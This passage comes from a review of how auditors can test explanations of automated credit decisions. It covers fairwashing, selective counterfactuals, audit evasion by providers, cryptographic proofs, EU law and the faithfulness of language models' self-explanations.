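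Dasgupta and colleagues proved that if every explanation is unique, no sample is large enough for an auditor to distinguish a system that scores 1 on both measures from one that scores 0.5. In US census data, hardly any two people had identical raw SHAP scores, so the estimated consistency was 0.02, although the true value is 1. Coarse rounding raised the estimate to 0.95. A provider could therefore undermine this test by putting exact figures in every explanation, and the auditor would have to group similar explanations before counting them.

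### Deleting the important features

Feature attributions are harder to test because a score does not predict the result of any particular query. Researchers often test them by deleting parts of the input. If an attribution ranks certain words in a text highest, the model's confidence in its answer should fall when we remove those words (the comprehensiveness test) and stay high when we keep only those words (the sufficiency test). The sufficiency test tries only one replacement for the other words, so passing it is far from proof that the kept words guarantee the answer.

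A text with most of its words missing is unlike anything the model saw in training. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) gives the example of a language model trained to classify single words as positive or negative. Suppose we test each word's importance by replacing it with a "mask" symbol and comparing the model's outputs for the two. The training data never contained that symbol, so the output for it depends largely on the model's random starting values and design. The test result therefore depends partly on factors unrelated to what the model learned about words.

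Our lender's model avoids this problem because every combination of its three features describes an ordinary applicant. A real credit model is harder to test because the auditor has to replace a deleted income with some value. An income of zero combined with a large mortgage may be as unlike the model's training data as a mask symbol.

As a remedy, Hase and colleagues added a copy of each training text that kept only 5% to 50% of its words. This lowered the models' accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on average, but raised it by up to 22.9 points on texts with missing words.

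Training models on incomplete texts also changed the test results substantially. On a dataset of yes-or-no questions, the researchers used random search to find the words whose removal most reduced the model's confidence. Removing them cut confidence by 56 points in ordinary models but only 32 points in models trained on incomplete texts. Hase and colleagues explain that unnatural inputs make it easier to find words that push the model's confidence to an extreme. A provider that wanted to pass a deletion test could search for such words and present them as its explanation. The remedy is little use to an outside auditor, who cannot retrain the provider's model.

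An auditor can instead replace the important words with realistic alternatives. In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) used a second language model as an editor. They hid the 10% of words that an attribution method ranked highest and asked the editor to fill the gaps in a way that would change the first model's answer. If the answer didn't change, they hid another 10%, and so on up to half of the text. They consider an attribution method more faithful when fewer words have to be replaced to change the answer.

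They counted an input as unnatural if the model found it less probable than 99% of the original texts. The results for a general-purpose model on sentences from film reviews, across three attribution methods, were:

| Replacement for the important words | Share of unnatural inputs |
|---|---|
| Mask symbol | 93–99% |
| Nothing (words erased) | 20–81% |
| Words chosen by an editor | 1–11% |

The choice of replacement also affected the conclusions. For this model, the attribution methods ranked similarly across three editors, but their rankings conflicted across the deletion methods. A version of the model trained on film reviews was much less sensitive, and treated almost none of the altered texts as unnatural, whichever replacement the researchers used. With one of the editors, changing that version's answer required hiding an average of 34% of the words when a simple gradient method chose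 them. When SHAP chose them, it required 44%, no better than choosing words at random (45%).

Realistic replacements also have a drawback. Unlike erasing a word, replacing it adds new information, which can change the answer for reasons unrelated to the original word. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh acknowledge that the editor may exploit shortcuts in the model under test.

*Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues, 2023) argues that when a separate program makes counterfactuals realistic, they partly reflect what that program has learned about the data instead of what the model has learned. The researchers used three methods to alter an image of a handwritten 9 until a classifier labelled it a 7. All three succeeded, but the images looked completely different, and the most convincing 7 came from the method that used a separate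 program. The paper's own method uses the model itself to judge what is realistic, but it needs the model's gradients, which query access does not provide.

### A provider that knows it is being tested

All these tests assume that the model gives an auditor the same answers it gives everyone else. The disguised models described earlier detected artificial inputs, but a provider may find it easier to recognise the auditor, since regulators often have to announce an audit in advance.

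Our lender could answer every test query with the rule "I and J". This rule has no incoherent pairs, so the auditor would learn nothing by comparing the answers with each other. The auditor needs a decision that the lender made outside the audit, such as an approval letter for a man with a high income and short employment. Resubmitting his data would produce a rejection that contradicts the letter.

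Meta reportedly did something similar to Japanese regulators. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters investigation into Meta's public library of advertisements. According to the investigation, Meta tracked the search terms that the regulators used to look for scam advertisements, then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the scams it found, instead of checking advertisements systematically.

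Recent research has measured how much a provider can hide in this way. Most of it concerns fairness audits, which compare how often two groups receive the favourable decision, but an auditor who tests explanations relies on the same answers. Godinot and colleagues show that the provider must falsify at least

(gap − permitted gap) × size of the smaller group

answers. If an auditor submits 200 men and 200 women and the gap is 0.01 too large, falsifying two answers is enough.

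The auditor can include k check queries, for which the true answers are already known. If the provider falsifies m of the n answers and each check query has a probability q of going unrecognised, the chance of catching it is

1 − (1 − q × m/n)^k

Even with 50 check queries that the provider never recognises, the auditor would catch two falsified answers out of 400 only 22% of the time.

Godinot and colleagues therefore propose hiding the real test among many other cases. The provider must answer a large set of cases, and the auditor uses a cryptographic technique called private information retrieval to read some of the answers without revealing which, so the provider has to falsify answers throughout the set. For a provider that hides half of its gap from an auditor with 50 check queries, they calculated that this raises the chance of detection from 68% to 90% for race in the COMPAS data.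 For language in a set of social media posts, the chance rose only from 1.5% to 2.8%, because the gap was tiny and the smaller group made up just 8% of the posts.

An auditor can also check the answers against independent data, as Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) propose in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*. If the auditor knows the correct answers for a set of cases, it can suspect a provider whose answers are wrong unusually often. The auditor must keep this data secret. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues proved that a provider who knows which sets of answers the auditor would accept can always find one that also looks fair.

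Even with secret data, providers could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points in experiments on US employment records and photographs of celebrities. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues found that increasing the number of test cases from 100 to 5,000 solved the problem for judging whether a celebrity was smiling, an easy task on which honest models make few mistakes. In the other three settings, the provider could still hide part of its gap among what looked like ordinary errors.

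A provider can also behave honestly during the audit and change its model afterwards. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, consider a provider whose new model must give the same answers as the old one on the audited cases but is otherwise free. They proved that it can widen the gap by at least

(N − B) / s

where B is the number of audited cases, s is the size of the larger group, and N is the number of decisions whose reversal would widen the gap. Suppose our lender has 1,000 male and 1,000 female applicants and approves 500 of the men and 250 of the women. It can widen the gap by approving the 500 rejected men or rejecting the 250 approved women, so N is 750. Even if an auditor chooses 400 cases as well as possible, the lender can widen the gap by 35 percentage points, from 25 to 60. This is a worst case, because it assumes that the lender can reverse any decision it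 likes.

To detect manipulation, auditors may need access to a model's internals more than they need additional queries. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, varied the number of queries, the auditor's computing power and the access to the model's internals. Queries and computing power mattered most for estimating a fairness gap. They also trained auditing programs to detect when a developer had passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another, and access to the internals was decisive for this task.

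Test answers can also be misleading when nobody intends to deceive. Auditors usually query language models through an API, the interface providers offer to programmers. Users of the finished product may get different answers because the provider adds steps such as personalisation and document retrieval. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) reports failing to reproduce the chatbots' behaviour with the controls the APIs offered.

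### Limited queries and rare cases

An honest model can also be difficult to test, because providers limit queries. Le Merrer and Trédan point out that a provider can block users who send too many, and may do so for legitimate security reasons. The 1,704 trials needed for sex and status in the German credit experiment would be conspicuous if submitted as loan applications. The auditor may also not know which features to vary, since one study of Facebook's advertising system observed up to 893 features for a single user.

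These limits are worse when the model rarely uses the hidden feature. If only one applicant in a thousand had a high income and short employment, an auditor changing the gender of random applicants would need 4,603 trials to find an incoherent pair with 99% confidence. Choosing cases more cleverly helps only if the auditor has some idea of where to look. Verma and colleagues cite an earlier proof that no strategy for choosing queries can outperform random sampling when the provider's model is flexible enough. An auditor can learn where to look from complaints. If a woman in A's position objects to her rejection, the auditor only needs to change the gender on her record to find an incoherent pair.

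## True but selective explanations, and how to bind the provider

Queries expose false statements, but they don't help against a letter like the one the lender can send applicant B, in which the stated reason and the counterfactual are both true and neither mentions gender. To object to that letter, an auditor needs a rule for deciding which of several true explanations the lender should have given.

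Hinns and colleagues propose a rule for counterfactuals. It starts from the admissible explanation space, which contains every counterfactual that the provider's models and methods could produce for this applicant:

E(x) = all outputs m(f, x), for every model f and every method m that the provider considered

A utility function then scores each counterfactual in the space, for instance by giving higher scores to those that change fewer features. A fixed rule breaks ties so that one counterfactual ranks first, and the provider has cherry-picked if it reports any other. Many methods use random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. Each seed counts as a separate method, so rerunning the search with a new seed may enlarge the space.

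### Changing the ranking afterwards

Hinns and colleagues work through the case of a 30-year-old woman with an income of €25,000 and a temporary job. A model rejects her loan application but would approve five changed versions of it:

| | Income | Gender | Job | Age | Features changed (rank) | Scaled distance (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e1 | €28,000 | man | temporary | 30 | 2 (1st) | 1.044 (2nd) |
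| e2 | €30,000 | woman | permanent | 35 | 3 (2nd) | 1.500 (4th) |
| e3 | €26,000 | woman | permanent | 31 | 3 (3rd) | 1.025 (1st) |
| e4 | €35,000 | man | temporary | 32 | 3 (4th) | 1.470 (3rd) |
| e5 | €30,000 | man | permanent | 35 | 4 (5th) | 1.803 (5th) |

Only e2 and e3 leave her gender unchanged. A lender that prefers to change few features, and breaks ties by the order in the table, must report e1 and so reveal the role of gender.

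Suppose the lender reports e3 anyway. When an auditor asks how it chose, it can say that it ranks counterfactuals by distance. It rescales income and age so that the lowest value among the six records is 0 and the highest is 1, and it counts a change of gender or job type as 1. The two distances that matter are

e1: √(0.3² + 1²) = 1.044

e3: √(0.1² + 1² + 0.2²) = 1.025

so e3 comes first. Distance is a standard measure, and an auditor would have no obvious reason to reject it. The result is fragile, though. If the lender had scaled income over a range of €200,000 and age over 60 years, e1 would have come first again. A lender can try several measures and several scales, then disclose only the combination that favours the letter it wants to send.

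Our lender can meet this definition and still send selective letters. Applicant A's two counterfactuals tie because each changes one feature. If the lender breaks ties alphabetically, employment comes before gender in every letter, so the lender never cherry-picks under the definition. Hinns and colleagues regard frequent ties as a sign that the ranking is too coarse, which is a criticism of the procedure rather than evidence of misconduct.

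### What an auditor can detect

Hinns and colleagues tested whether an auditor could detect selective explanations on US census income data, using a random forest and DiCE's random search with ten seeds. Their hypothetical provider secretly avoided counterfactuals that changed sex, relationship or marital status. They gave the auditor full procedural access (the code, the seeds and the stated utility), so she could recompute the ranking.

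The number of cases needed to catch the provider depended on which utility it claimed to use. When it claimed to minimise distance, ten cases were enough, because some of the reported counterfactuals were further from the applicant than others in the space. When it claimed to minimise the number of changed features, the first ten cases showed no discrepancy, but in eight of the first 100, the reported counterfactual changed more features than necessary.

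If 8% of cases expose a provider, an auditor who checks ten random cases has a 43% chance of missing all of them, and she needs to check 56 to have a 99% chance of finding at least one. Even then, she is checking the provider's choices against the utility it stated. A provider can pass any number of these checks by stating a different utility under which all of its choices rank first.

With partial access, the auditor lacks some of this information, such as the seeds. The researchers ran the same search 200 times, varying the seed of either the model or the search. In half the runs the search could change any feature, and in the other half it could change any except the sensitive ones. They paired the runs by seed and compared the average number of changed features over 500 people.

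In 25 of the 100 pairs, the restricted search changed fewer features on average than the unrestricted one, even though every counterfactual available to it was also available to the unrestricted search. DiCE's random search swaps one feature for a value from another record, then two, and so on, and stops as soon as the decision changes, without looking for the best counterfactual. Excluding some features can therefore keep it from making pointless changes.

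The restriction had the expected effect in the other 75 pairs, so comparing matched runs can reveal it, but an auditor who receives only one set of explanations has no unrestricted run to compare it with. Changing the random seed of the search often moved the averages more than the restriction did, and switching between DiCE's search methods moved them even more. These results come from one dataset and one family of methods, but most counterfactual programs also don't search exhaustively.

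An auditor who has only the letters and can't rule out any model or method must treat every possible counterfactual as admissible. Hinns and colleagues prove that in this case she cannot tell whether the provider cherry-picked.

### When the provider names its type of model

If a provider commits itself to a simple type of model, an auditor can look for behavior that such a model couldn't produce. Hinns and colleagues imagine a provider that claims to use a linear model but approves women only if they earn more than €50,000 and men only if they don't. A linear model adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold, so a higher income must either help everyone or hurt everyone.

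Two letters are enough to refute this provider's claim. If the provider writes to a woman that the model would have approved her if she had earned more, and to a man that it would have approved him if he had earned less, no linear model could have produced both explanations. The researchers state the general principle in terms of VC dimension, which measures how complex a pattern of decisions a family of models can produce. If the explanations imply a more complex pattern than the family allows, the provider has misdescribed its model or its method.

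This test would not catch our lender because its rule is already linear. It approves an applicant exactly when 2I + J + M is at least 3. Hinns and colleagues note that banks have long favoured linear scorecards out of custom rather than legal obligation. A lender could accurately describe its model as an ordinary scorecard and still omit gender from every letter.

### How much a surrogate can hide

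A provider that publishes a surrogate chooses among many candidates in the same way. Here the auditor can at least limit what the provider is hiding. Each decision that the surrogate gets wrong changes a group's approval rate by no more than that decision's share of the group, so

true gap ≤ published gap + error on men + error on women

where each error is the share of that group's decisions on which the surrogate disagrees with the model. Our lender's published rule shows no gap and is wrong about a quarter of the men and none of the women. The true gap can therefore be at most 25 percentage points, which is exactly what it is. A surrogate that matches 97% of the decisions in each group can hide at most 6 points. The auditor has to measure these errors on real decisions, not on a sample that the provider picked.

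Comparing the two errors with each other is less reliable. If the lender's data had a few more features to distinguish applicants by, the lender could publish a rule that wrongly rejects one man in eight and wrongly approves one woman in eight. The rule would approve 3/8 of each group, with a fidelity of 87.5% for both, so the comparison would show no difference.

*Washing the Unwashable* (Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, 2022) studies this comparison and is the basis for Hinns and colleagues' warning that detection cannot eliminate fairwashing. In their second fairwashing paper, Aïvodji and colleagues suggest measuring the range of unfairness among all high-fidelity surrogates. A regulator can use this range to judge how much room the provider had to mislead, but not whether it did.

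### The case against explanations between adversaries

Some researchers conclude that nobody should rely on such explanations in a dispute. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative settings, such as a company debugging its own model, from adversarial ones, such as a bank answering a customer who may sue it. Everyone in a cooperative setting wants the most informative explanation, whereas the bank wants one that nobody can contest.

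They argue that a complicated model has no unique true reason for a decision, so whoever produces the explanation must make choices, and a provider can make all of them in its own favour without breaking any rule. The provider chooses the explanation method, the method's settings, the data the method compares the applicant against, and the model itself.

A provider that dislikes the explanations its model yields can train another model that is about as accurate but yields different explanations. On a breast cancer dataset, Bordt and colleagues trained a linear regression and a random forest with similarly low error. The linear model had many counterfactuals that changed a single feature, while the forest had none. On the German credit data, fewer than half of a typical person's counterfactuals for a boosted-tree model also worked for logistic regression.

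Second, an auditor needs to query the model to check whether an explanation fits it at all. Bordt and colleagues argue that an auditor who can do that should ignore the explanations and test the decisions directly for discrimination. Even reading the source code wouldn't show whether the explanations are correct, because there is no correct explanation to compare them with.

The first step is too strong, because although a provider can choose among several sufficient reasons, the model and the range of possible inputs determine the complete list. Bordt and colleagues are right about attributions and single counterfactuals, the explanations providers usually offer.

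The second step is good advice for an auditor who can send thousands of queries. If the auditor can send only a few, explanations still help, because in them the provider commits to claims that a few queries can refute. The search for incoherent pairs depends on the provider's list of admitted features. A rejected applicant who wants to know how to succeed next time also needs an explanation, which statistics about discrimination would not give her.

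Bordt and colleagues add that an explanation builds trust only if the recipient can test it and the two sides will keep dealing with each other. A bank that rejects an applicant once has little to lose by misleading her. The remedies below try to take away the bank's choices instead of relying on its reputation.

### Fixing the procedure before the decisions

The simplest remedy is to make the provider state its procedure in advance. Hinns and colleagues want it to disclose every setting and seed, and the amount of computation allowed. The provider should express that amount as a number of search steps, because a time limit gives different results on a faster computer. If a method needs random numbers, a policy should determine the seeds, or the provider should combine the results from several seeds.

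A provider that can choose the random seed can rerun a search until it gets an explanation it likes. Suppose our lender's search returns either of A's two counterfactuals with equal probability, and only one mentions gender. If the lender can try ten seeds and report whichever result it prefers, it can almost always avoid mentioning gender, because the chance that all ten results mention it is 1 in 1,024. If someone else fixes one seed per applicant, the lender can't choose among results. If ten women in A's position then pooled their letters, at least one letter would almost certainly mention gender, because the chance that none did is also 1 in 1,024.

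Advance disclosure would also have stopped the lender in the loan table from switching to distance after seeing that e1 came first. But it would not prevent a procedure that hides gender by design. The lender could announce before its first decision that its search never changes an applicant's gender. It would have a legitimate reason, since people want advice they can act on.

For this reason, Hinns and colleagues want regulators or whole industries to set the standards, including the permitted types of model, the utility, and the features a search may change. A standard for lenders would need to distinguish counterfactuals meant as advice, which can sensibly hold gender fixed, from those meant to help someone contest a decision, which must be free to change it.

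A fixed procedure also has to be the one that the provider really followed, and rerunning the disclosed code cannot prove that.

### Complete sets instead of single explanations

Requiring a provider to report every counterfactual would prevent it from choosing among them, but there can be too many to be useful. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for every individual in the German credit data, using a common type of model. Many of these change the same features by different amounts, so listing only the minimal sets of features to change would shorten the list. It can still contain dozens of sets, more than a rejected applicant is likely to read.

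Completeness is also hard to verify from outside. An auditor can prove that a list is incomplete with one query, if they happen to try a change that the provider left out. Proving that it is complete requires examining the whole space of possible changes, which Hinns and colleagues point out is rarely feasible when the space is large.

A regulator could ask for much less. For each rejected applicant, the lender would report one minimal change set that includes gender, or state that none exists. A's report would contain {M} and B's would contain {I, M}. This requirement works only for features the regulator thinks to name. A lender that uses postcodes as a stand-in for ethnicity could truthfully answer that its model does not use ethnicity.

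### Proving that the stated method ran

Providers often refuse to open their models, saying they are trade secrets. Outsiders can still use cryptography to check some claims about a secret model. A commitment is a short string computed from secret data, such as a model's weights. It reveals nothing about the data, and the provider cannot later present different data that match it. The provider can then use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a statement about the data is true without revealing anything else about the data.

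Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, applied both tools to LIME:

1. Before it receives any applications, the provider commits to its weights, to LIME's settings and to a secret random number. The layout of the model is public.
2. The applicant submits her data with a random number of her own. The two numbers together determine which altered copies of her data LIME will use, so neither side can pick them.
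3. The provider returns the decision, the LIME scores and a proof. The proof covers the model's output for each altered copy and the calculation of the scores from those outputs.
4. The applicant's software checks the proof against the public commitments.

The calculation of the scores is awkward to prove because LIME finds them by minimising an error function. Yadav and colleagues let the provider do this outside the proof and then prove only that the answer is nearly the best one. Every minimisation of this kind has a companion problem, its dual, whose values are never higher than the lowest achievable error. If L is the error for the reported scores and D is any value of the dual, then

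L − lowest achievable error ≤ L − D

The provider supplies a D close to L, and the proof confirms that the difference is small.

They tested the system on US census, Taiwanese credit card and German credit data, with 300 altered copies per explanation. Proving an explanation from a small neural network took at most about 1.5 minutes on a server with 64 processors. Checking the proof took about 0.12 seconds, and the proof was about 13 kilobytes. Representing the weights with four decimal places, as the cryptographic software requires, lowered the networks' accuracy by about 1%.

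LIME's explanation is of little use to an applicant who is so far from the threshold that nearly all the altered copies receive the same decision she did. Yadav and colleagues therefore built a second version, BorderLIME. It steps outwards from the applicant in several random directions until the decision changes, then explains the nearest point where it changed. Proving that these steps were followed took 4.85 minutes, compared with 1.17 minutes for the equivalent version of ordinary LIME.

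The system would stop our lender from using several of the tricks described earlier: setting A's gender score to zero, running LIME on an invented model, or using one model for her and another for the next applicant, as long as both applicants check against the same public commitment. Unlike the tests that compare many people's explanations, the system lets an individual check her own explanation alone.

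Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that a provider can still commit to a model trained to produce innocent explanations for biased decisions. The proof would then correctly certify a misleading explanation. The provider also chooses the settings it commits to, including how many scores to report. The experiments reported the top five of between 14 and 23 features, and a provider could pick a number small enough that gender is usually left out. The proof covers LIME scores, not counterfactuals, so the lender would not have to tell A or B about a counterfactual that involves gender.

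Ruling out a model trained to deceive would take a proof of training, which shows that the provider followed a declared recipe on committed data. The proof would expose an undeclared step that suppresses gender's score, but would not show that the data or the recipe were fair. Such proofs take a lot of computation for large models. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving a single step of fine-tuning (further training) takes two to four minutes for language models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself.

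### Larger models and stronger claims

The networks in the *ExpProof* experiments had only two layers of 16 units. Xia and colleagues report that proving one run of a 13-billion-parameter language model on a text of about 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) takes 803 seconds on a data-centre processor. At that rate, the 300 runs for one LIME explanation would take about 67 hours. Their review also lists a company's system that certifies the output of a 31-billion-parameter model at 53 tokens per second. The two figures aren't directly comparable, but proving time clearly depends a great deal on the proof system.

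Methods that use less computation to check which model ran offer weaker assurance. Secure hardware is fast but requires trust in the manufacturer, and statistical fingerprints of a model's internal values can detect a substitution only with some probability.

Other proofs concern the model's behaviour rather than the explanation method. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) proves local robustness, meaning that every input within a given distance of a particular one receives the same decision. For a network with more than 2.9 million parameters, generating the proof takes five minutes and checking it takes ten seconds. Earlier proofs of fairness, a related property, handled models with only about 100 parameters. As in *ExpProof*, the provider does the computationally intensive search outside the proof and then proves that the result is valid.

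A provider that calls a counterfactual the closest one is claiming that no smaller change would alter the decision, which is almost exactly local robustness, though Zhong and colleagues do not discuss explanations. Requiring a proof of local robustness could therefore catch Slack and colleagues' manipulated networks without the random sampling an auditor would otherwise need, because the provider could not prove the distance it reported. A similar proof could in principle cover a sufficient reason, by fixing some features and letting the others take any value.

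Nobody appears to have built either version. The underlying method calculates limits on the model's output, and these limits become loose over a wide range of inputs, so it might fail to prove that a reason is sufficient even when it is. A proof about distance also has the same problem as the loan table, since it depends on how much a change of gender counts toward the distance.

### Readable models

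A provider could instead use a model that people can read, so that nobody has to explain it afterwards. Our lender's model is already simple enough to read, and the problem arises because the lender keeps it secret. Anyone who saw "I and (J or M)" would know at once that it favours men, and could work out every sufficient reason and counterfactual by hand.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that a society unwilling to give providers any discretion should forbid black-box models and require interpretable or otherwise constrained ones. They expect interpretable models' explanations to be harder to manipulate, but they knew of no research that had tested this in an adversarial setting.

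A published rule list may be a surrogate, as in fairwashing, so the public still needs evidence that the provider uses it for real decisions. A commitment and a proof for each decision could supply that evidence, and would require much less computation for a short rule than for a large network. The provider can also choose among many readable models of similar accuracy, and may prefer one in which a permitted feature, such as a postcode, acts as a proxy for a forbidden one. Anyone could read that rule, but they would still need data about the applicants to see its effects.

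### What EU law requires

EU law imposes duties on the lender but does not prescribe any of these remedies. The judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22) settled part of what the GDPR requires. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, the explanation must enable a person to "understand and challenge the automated decision". MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) adds that people must be able to understand which of their personal data the firm used.

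The lender would breach this duty if its letters mentioned only income and employment, even if everything in them were true. Its model used both A's and B's gender, so the letters would not tell either woman which of her data the lender used, and they would not help A challenge the decision on the ground that matters most.

The lender might not be caught. The judgment does not give applicants query access or a complete list of counterfactuals, and a letter that leaves out gender looks no different from an honest one. The lender would run a serious risk of being caught if it claimed trade secrecy, because an authority or a court would then see the material. A list of decisions like the one the Vienna expert wanted, with the applicants' features attached, would probably show that a man with the same income and employment as A was approved.

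Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a separate right to an explanation of decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them and rest on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. If an affected person asks, the deployer, the Act's term for whoever uses the system, must give a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) confirms that systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

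Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. The GDPR provisions concern solely automated decisions, so Article 86 could matter most when a bank employee makes the final decision based on a score. The lender would find it hard to leave gender out of the main elements of the decision on A, because changing her gender alone would have reversed the rejection. B is less well protected because her low income was enough for the rejection by itself, so the lender could argue that income was the main element and gender was not.

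The date from which people can use Article 86 is debatable. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act, was in force by 29 July 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains that the Act still applies generally from 2 August 2026 and that the amendment postpones only some obligations. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* identifies the postponed part as sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which now apply to systems like the lender's from 2 December 2027.

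Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a plain reading it has applied since August 2026. But the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so a lender could argue that its model does not legally count as high-risk until those rules apply. If the lender's decisions are fully automated, A and B can rely on the GDPR right in the meantime, because it already applies.

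## Counterfactuals and feature rankings that language models give about themselves

The lender could have a language model read each application and write a decision. The same model can then explain the decision, and researchers call the result a self-explanation. Applicant A could ask the model which facts counted against her and what would have got her the loan. She would have both answers in seconds without LIME or a solver, and the lender would only need to give her a chat window. But a language model writes an explanation as it writes everything else, a word or part of a word at a time, and nothing forces the explanation to match the process that produced the decision.

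An auditor can test both answers by querying the model, just as with explanations from a provider.

### Asking again in a fresh session

Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, turned this into a procedure that needs only query access. In their example, Llama 2 rejects a candidate for a senior software job. The researchers ask it to change at most five words of the CV so that it would answer yes, and it replaces a biology degree with one in computer science. They then submit the edited CV with the original question in a new session. The model answers yes, so the counterfactual is true of the model.

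They tested the model's reports about important words in a similar way:

| Request to the model | Text for the new session | The explanation passes if the model |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the text so that the answer changes | The edited text | gives the requested answer |
| List the words without which nobody could answer | The original with those words masked | answers "unknown" |
| Mask the important words | The text as the model masked it | answers "unknown" |

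The researchers told the model that words might be missing and offered "unknown" as a possible answer. If the model still classifies a text without the listed words, those words were not necessary for the classification.

The check needs a fresh session because the old one contains the first answer and a request for a text that would reverse it. That context may lead the model to give the opposite answer even if the edit alone would not have changed it. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, measured this effect for seven models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on six datasets. For one model on a set of school mathematics problems, either 0% or 86% of the counterfactuals passed, depending on whether the earlier conversation remained in the model's context. An auditor who uses a consumer chatbot should also turn off any memory it keeps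 between conversations.

In Madsen and colleagues' experiments, results depended on the model, the task and the type of explanation. The larger Llama 2 model gave reliable counterfactuals only when classifying the sentiment of film reviews. Its lists of important words were reliable only on two other tasks, judging whether one text implies another and answering simple questions about where people are. For film reviews, Mistral 7B gave the best word lists, while Falcon 40B did best at masking the important words itself. All these models date from 2023. A failed check shows that one explanation was false, but a different prompt might have produced a true one.

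Passing the check shows only that the altered words form a change set, so at least one of them is relevant to the answer. It does not show that all of them are relevant, that the list is complete, or that the words guarantee the answer. A model can therefore pass by altering too many words. Madsen and colleagues point out that a model could mask the entire text, which would be useless to people, although they did not see this happen.

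### Valid or minimal, but seldom both

A counterfactual is valid if the model actually decides differently on the changed input. Suppose the lender's language model follows the same rule as the original formula. If applicant B asks it for a counterfactual, it could describe the ideal applicant, a man with a high income and long employment. The model would approve him, so the counterfactual is valid, but B does not learn which of the three changes she needed. If she asks for the smallest change, the model might name a high income alone, which would only put her in A's position.

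In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) found that language models make both mistakes. The researchers built three tasks small enough to test every possible input: predicting from age and education whether someone earns more than $50,000 (1,920 combinations), whether a house costs more than $1.5 million (1,600), and whether a patient has heart disease (1,936). They ran seven models on every combination, so they knew the nearest input that would reverse each answer.

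They measured distance by averaging the changes in all the features, each as a share of that feature's range. The distance between opposite extremes of a dataset is 1. They then calculated

excess distance = distance to the model's counterfactual − distance to the nearest valid one

For B, the ideal applicant is at a distance of 1, and the nearest approved applicant is at 2/3, so the excess is 1/3.

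| | Asked for a counterfactual | Asked for the smallest change |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, income task, average of seven models | 97% | 36% |
| Exactly the nearest, average over all tasks | 2.9% | 14.9% |
| Excess distance of o3's valid answers: income, houses, heart disease | 0.16, 0.42, 0.50 | 0.02, 0.01, 0.02 |

When OpenAI's o3 was not asked for a small change, it always gave a valid counterfactual, but often an extreme one. When it had to raise a house's predicted price above $1.5 million, it proposed the largest house in the dataset, with every feature at its maximum, in 46% of cases. When it was asked for a small change, only about 40% of its counterfactuals were valid. No model found the nearest counterfactual more than 32% of the time on any task.

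Unstable answers do not explain the failures, since 91.4% of Llama 3.3 70B's invalid counterfactuals stayed invalid under all 50 rewordings of the income question. Trouble calculating distances does not explain the best models' failures either, since o3 identified the closest of four houses in all 1,000 trials.

The models may instead have failed to predict their own answers. Mayne and colleagues read 30 samples of the reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 70B wrote before answering. The model compared distances correctly but never tried to predict its own response, and it often referred to the classifier as if it were a separate system. When the researchers told it to predict its own response to each candidate, the share of valid counterfactuals rose only from 21.4% to 23.3%. They suggest that models fail at this because training rewards them for learning about the world but not for predicting what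 they would do in another conversation.

The tasks had only two to four features, and Mayne and colleagues expect models to find realistic cases harder. The newest models they tested were o3, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all from early 2025. The percentages may not apply to later models, but we can't assume those models have solved the problem, because more capable models did not clearly do better in this experiment.

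### Larger models and easier tasks

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, found a much clearer benefit from model size. They tested ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on classifying the sentiment of film reviews and judging whether one sentence implies another. Each model classified a text, edited it to reverse the classification, and then classified the edited version. The flip rate is the share of edits that changed the model's answer.

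The flip rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. On film reviews, the smallest Llama model reversed its own answer 4% of the time and the largest 89%, averaged over three ways of asking. The rate can't keep rising at that pace, because the largest models are already close to 100%. The study appeared in September 2026, but both model families date from 2024, and it included none of the leading commercial models.

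These results don't contradict Mayne and colleagues' findings. Kalyvas and colleagues measured how close each edited text was to the original, but nobody can search all possible texts for the nearest one that would flip the answer. Replacing "dull" with "engaging" changes one word of a review but may change its sentiment far more than necessary. A large model could therefore have a high flip rate and still make larger changes than it needs to.

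A high flip rate also doesn't show that a model can predict its own quirks. Most people would agree on how to turn a bad review into a good one, and Madsen and colleagues note that a model could pass by imitating people well enough at both tasks, without any special knowledge of itself. Imitation is less likely to help when a model decides for a reason people wouldn't expect. If the lender's language model favoured men, general knowledge about lending would suggest an explanation based on income and employment, which could easily be wrong for B.

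### Naming the evidence before editing it

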